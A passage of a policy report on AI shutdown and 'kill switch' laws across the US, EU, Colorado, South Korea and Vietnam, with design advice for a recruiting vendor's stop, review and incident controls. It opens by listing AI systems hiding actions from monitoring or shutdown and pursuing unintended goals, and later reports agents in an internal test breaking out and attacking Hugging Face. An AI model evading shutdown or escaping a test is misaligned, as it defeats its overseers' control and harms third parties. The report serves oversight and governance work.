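- a system hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

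The firm would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then have to verify this, for example by inspection. The EU AI Act has no equivalent. The firm could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the request would not suspend the order. Disobeying the order could cost the firm up to $20 million a day.

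The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which leaves a gap. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a test would no longer fit that definition once the agents had reached the open internet. But the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing", and a firm in OpenAI's position could therefore argue that the bill did not apply.

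In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill was still before a House subcommittee in early October, according to Perez. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then will lapse.

The recruiting vendor is too small for the bill to cover, but the bill might cover its model supplier. An order against the supplier could cut off the vendor's agents mid-task, with little or no warning. The vendor should treat the sudden loss of its model as another kind of stop and plan how its system would reach a safe state.

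### Work that passes between firms

Colorado's law is clearest about work that several firms share. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that, under the October draft, the firm making the decision keeps its duties even if a third party runs the tool. For example, an employer could not refuse a review on the ground that an outside agent had produced the ranking.

The statute also treats a firm as a developer if it makes a component intended for use in such a tool. The outside firm that checks qualifications for the recruiting vendor would probably be a developer and would have to supply information about its agent's known limitations. But a firm is not a developer if someone builds its component into the tool without the firm's actual knowledge. That exception would probably protect the operator of an agent that the orchestrating agent found in a directory and hired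 for a few minutes.

Colorado's law also excludes routine scheduling and the communication of decisions from its definition of consequential decisions. A sub-agent that only sends rejection letters would therefore fall outside the law, although it would probably count as part of the high-risk system under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The difference has little effect on human review, because the candidate is challenging the ranking rather than the letter, but it would matter a great deal for a stop, which has to halt the letters too.

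In Vietnam, a firm that builds part of an AI system and controls its technical methods can count as a developer, so the duty to suspend after a serious incident may extend to the firm that built a sub-agent. A South Korean agency could send a shutdown request to each firm in a chain, but it would first have to identify them. Neither country's law requires the firms to coordinate a stop.

Voluntary guidance covers some of these gaps. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that perform inconsistently with their intended use, and for someone to be clearly responsible for using those mechanisms. This covers both overriding and stopping a system, but the framework does not explain how to deactivate a chain of agents.

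In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework recommends limiting each agent's tools and permissions, giving agents traceable identities, and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It is voluntary, but a vendor that followed it would find it easier to stop a single agent.

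### One design for several laws

A vendor that sells the recruiting system in the EU, the UK, Colorado, South Korea and Vietnam can meet most of these requirements by building one set of controls to the strictest version of each.

| Control | Where it helps | Version to build |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a person who can change the result | All five | A reviewer who meets Colorado's definition and can intervene in any case, as in the EU |
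| A stop that reaches every agent | EU, South Korea and Vietnam | A halt in a safe state, as in the EU, which the vendor can also trigger itself |
| A contact point for official orders | EU, South Korea and Vietnam | Someone who can verify an order and act on it at any hour |
| Records of decisions and versions | All five | Three years for records that show compliance in Colorado, and at least six months for EU logs |

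The review control saves the most work because an officer who reads the primary evidence and can change the result could both serve as an overseer under Article 14 and handle requests for review in Colorado and the UK. The vendor would have to add a way for candidates to make those requests, which Article 14 does not require.

A vendor can also use one stop control to comply with several laws, but the control needs to work separately for each country. If a South Korean agency requests a shutdown, the vendor should be able to halt the Korean service without interrupting recruitment in Germany. Otherwise it might have to shut the service down everywhere, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. The vendor could avoid this by recording the country of each task and giving each country's agents separate credentials. It would still need a global stop for faults that affect every customer.

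The contact point has to guard against impostors. Any central agency in South Korea can request a shutdown, so the vendor can't rely on a list of one or two approved officials. It could hold all outgoing letters while it calls the agency back on a published number. Foreign providers of high-risk systems in Vietnam must have a legal point of contact there in any case.

Some settings have to differ between countries. The vendor could let UK employers release unreviewed rejections after telling candidates how to contest them, but should turn that setting off for EU employers without a GDPR exception. It should also not keep every candidate's file for the three years Colorado requires, because European law limits how long personal data can be kept.

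A vendor can design its incident procedure around the shortest deadline. Vietnam requires a provider to notify the authority at the same time as it acts on a serious incident, while the EU usually allows up to 15 days. The vendor can prepare a short first notice that lists the fault, the affected countries and the agents that have stopped, send it in Vietnam immediately, and use it as the start of its EU report.
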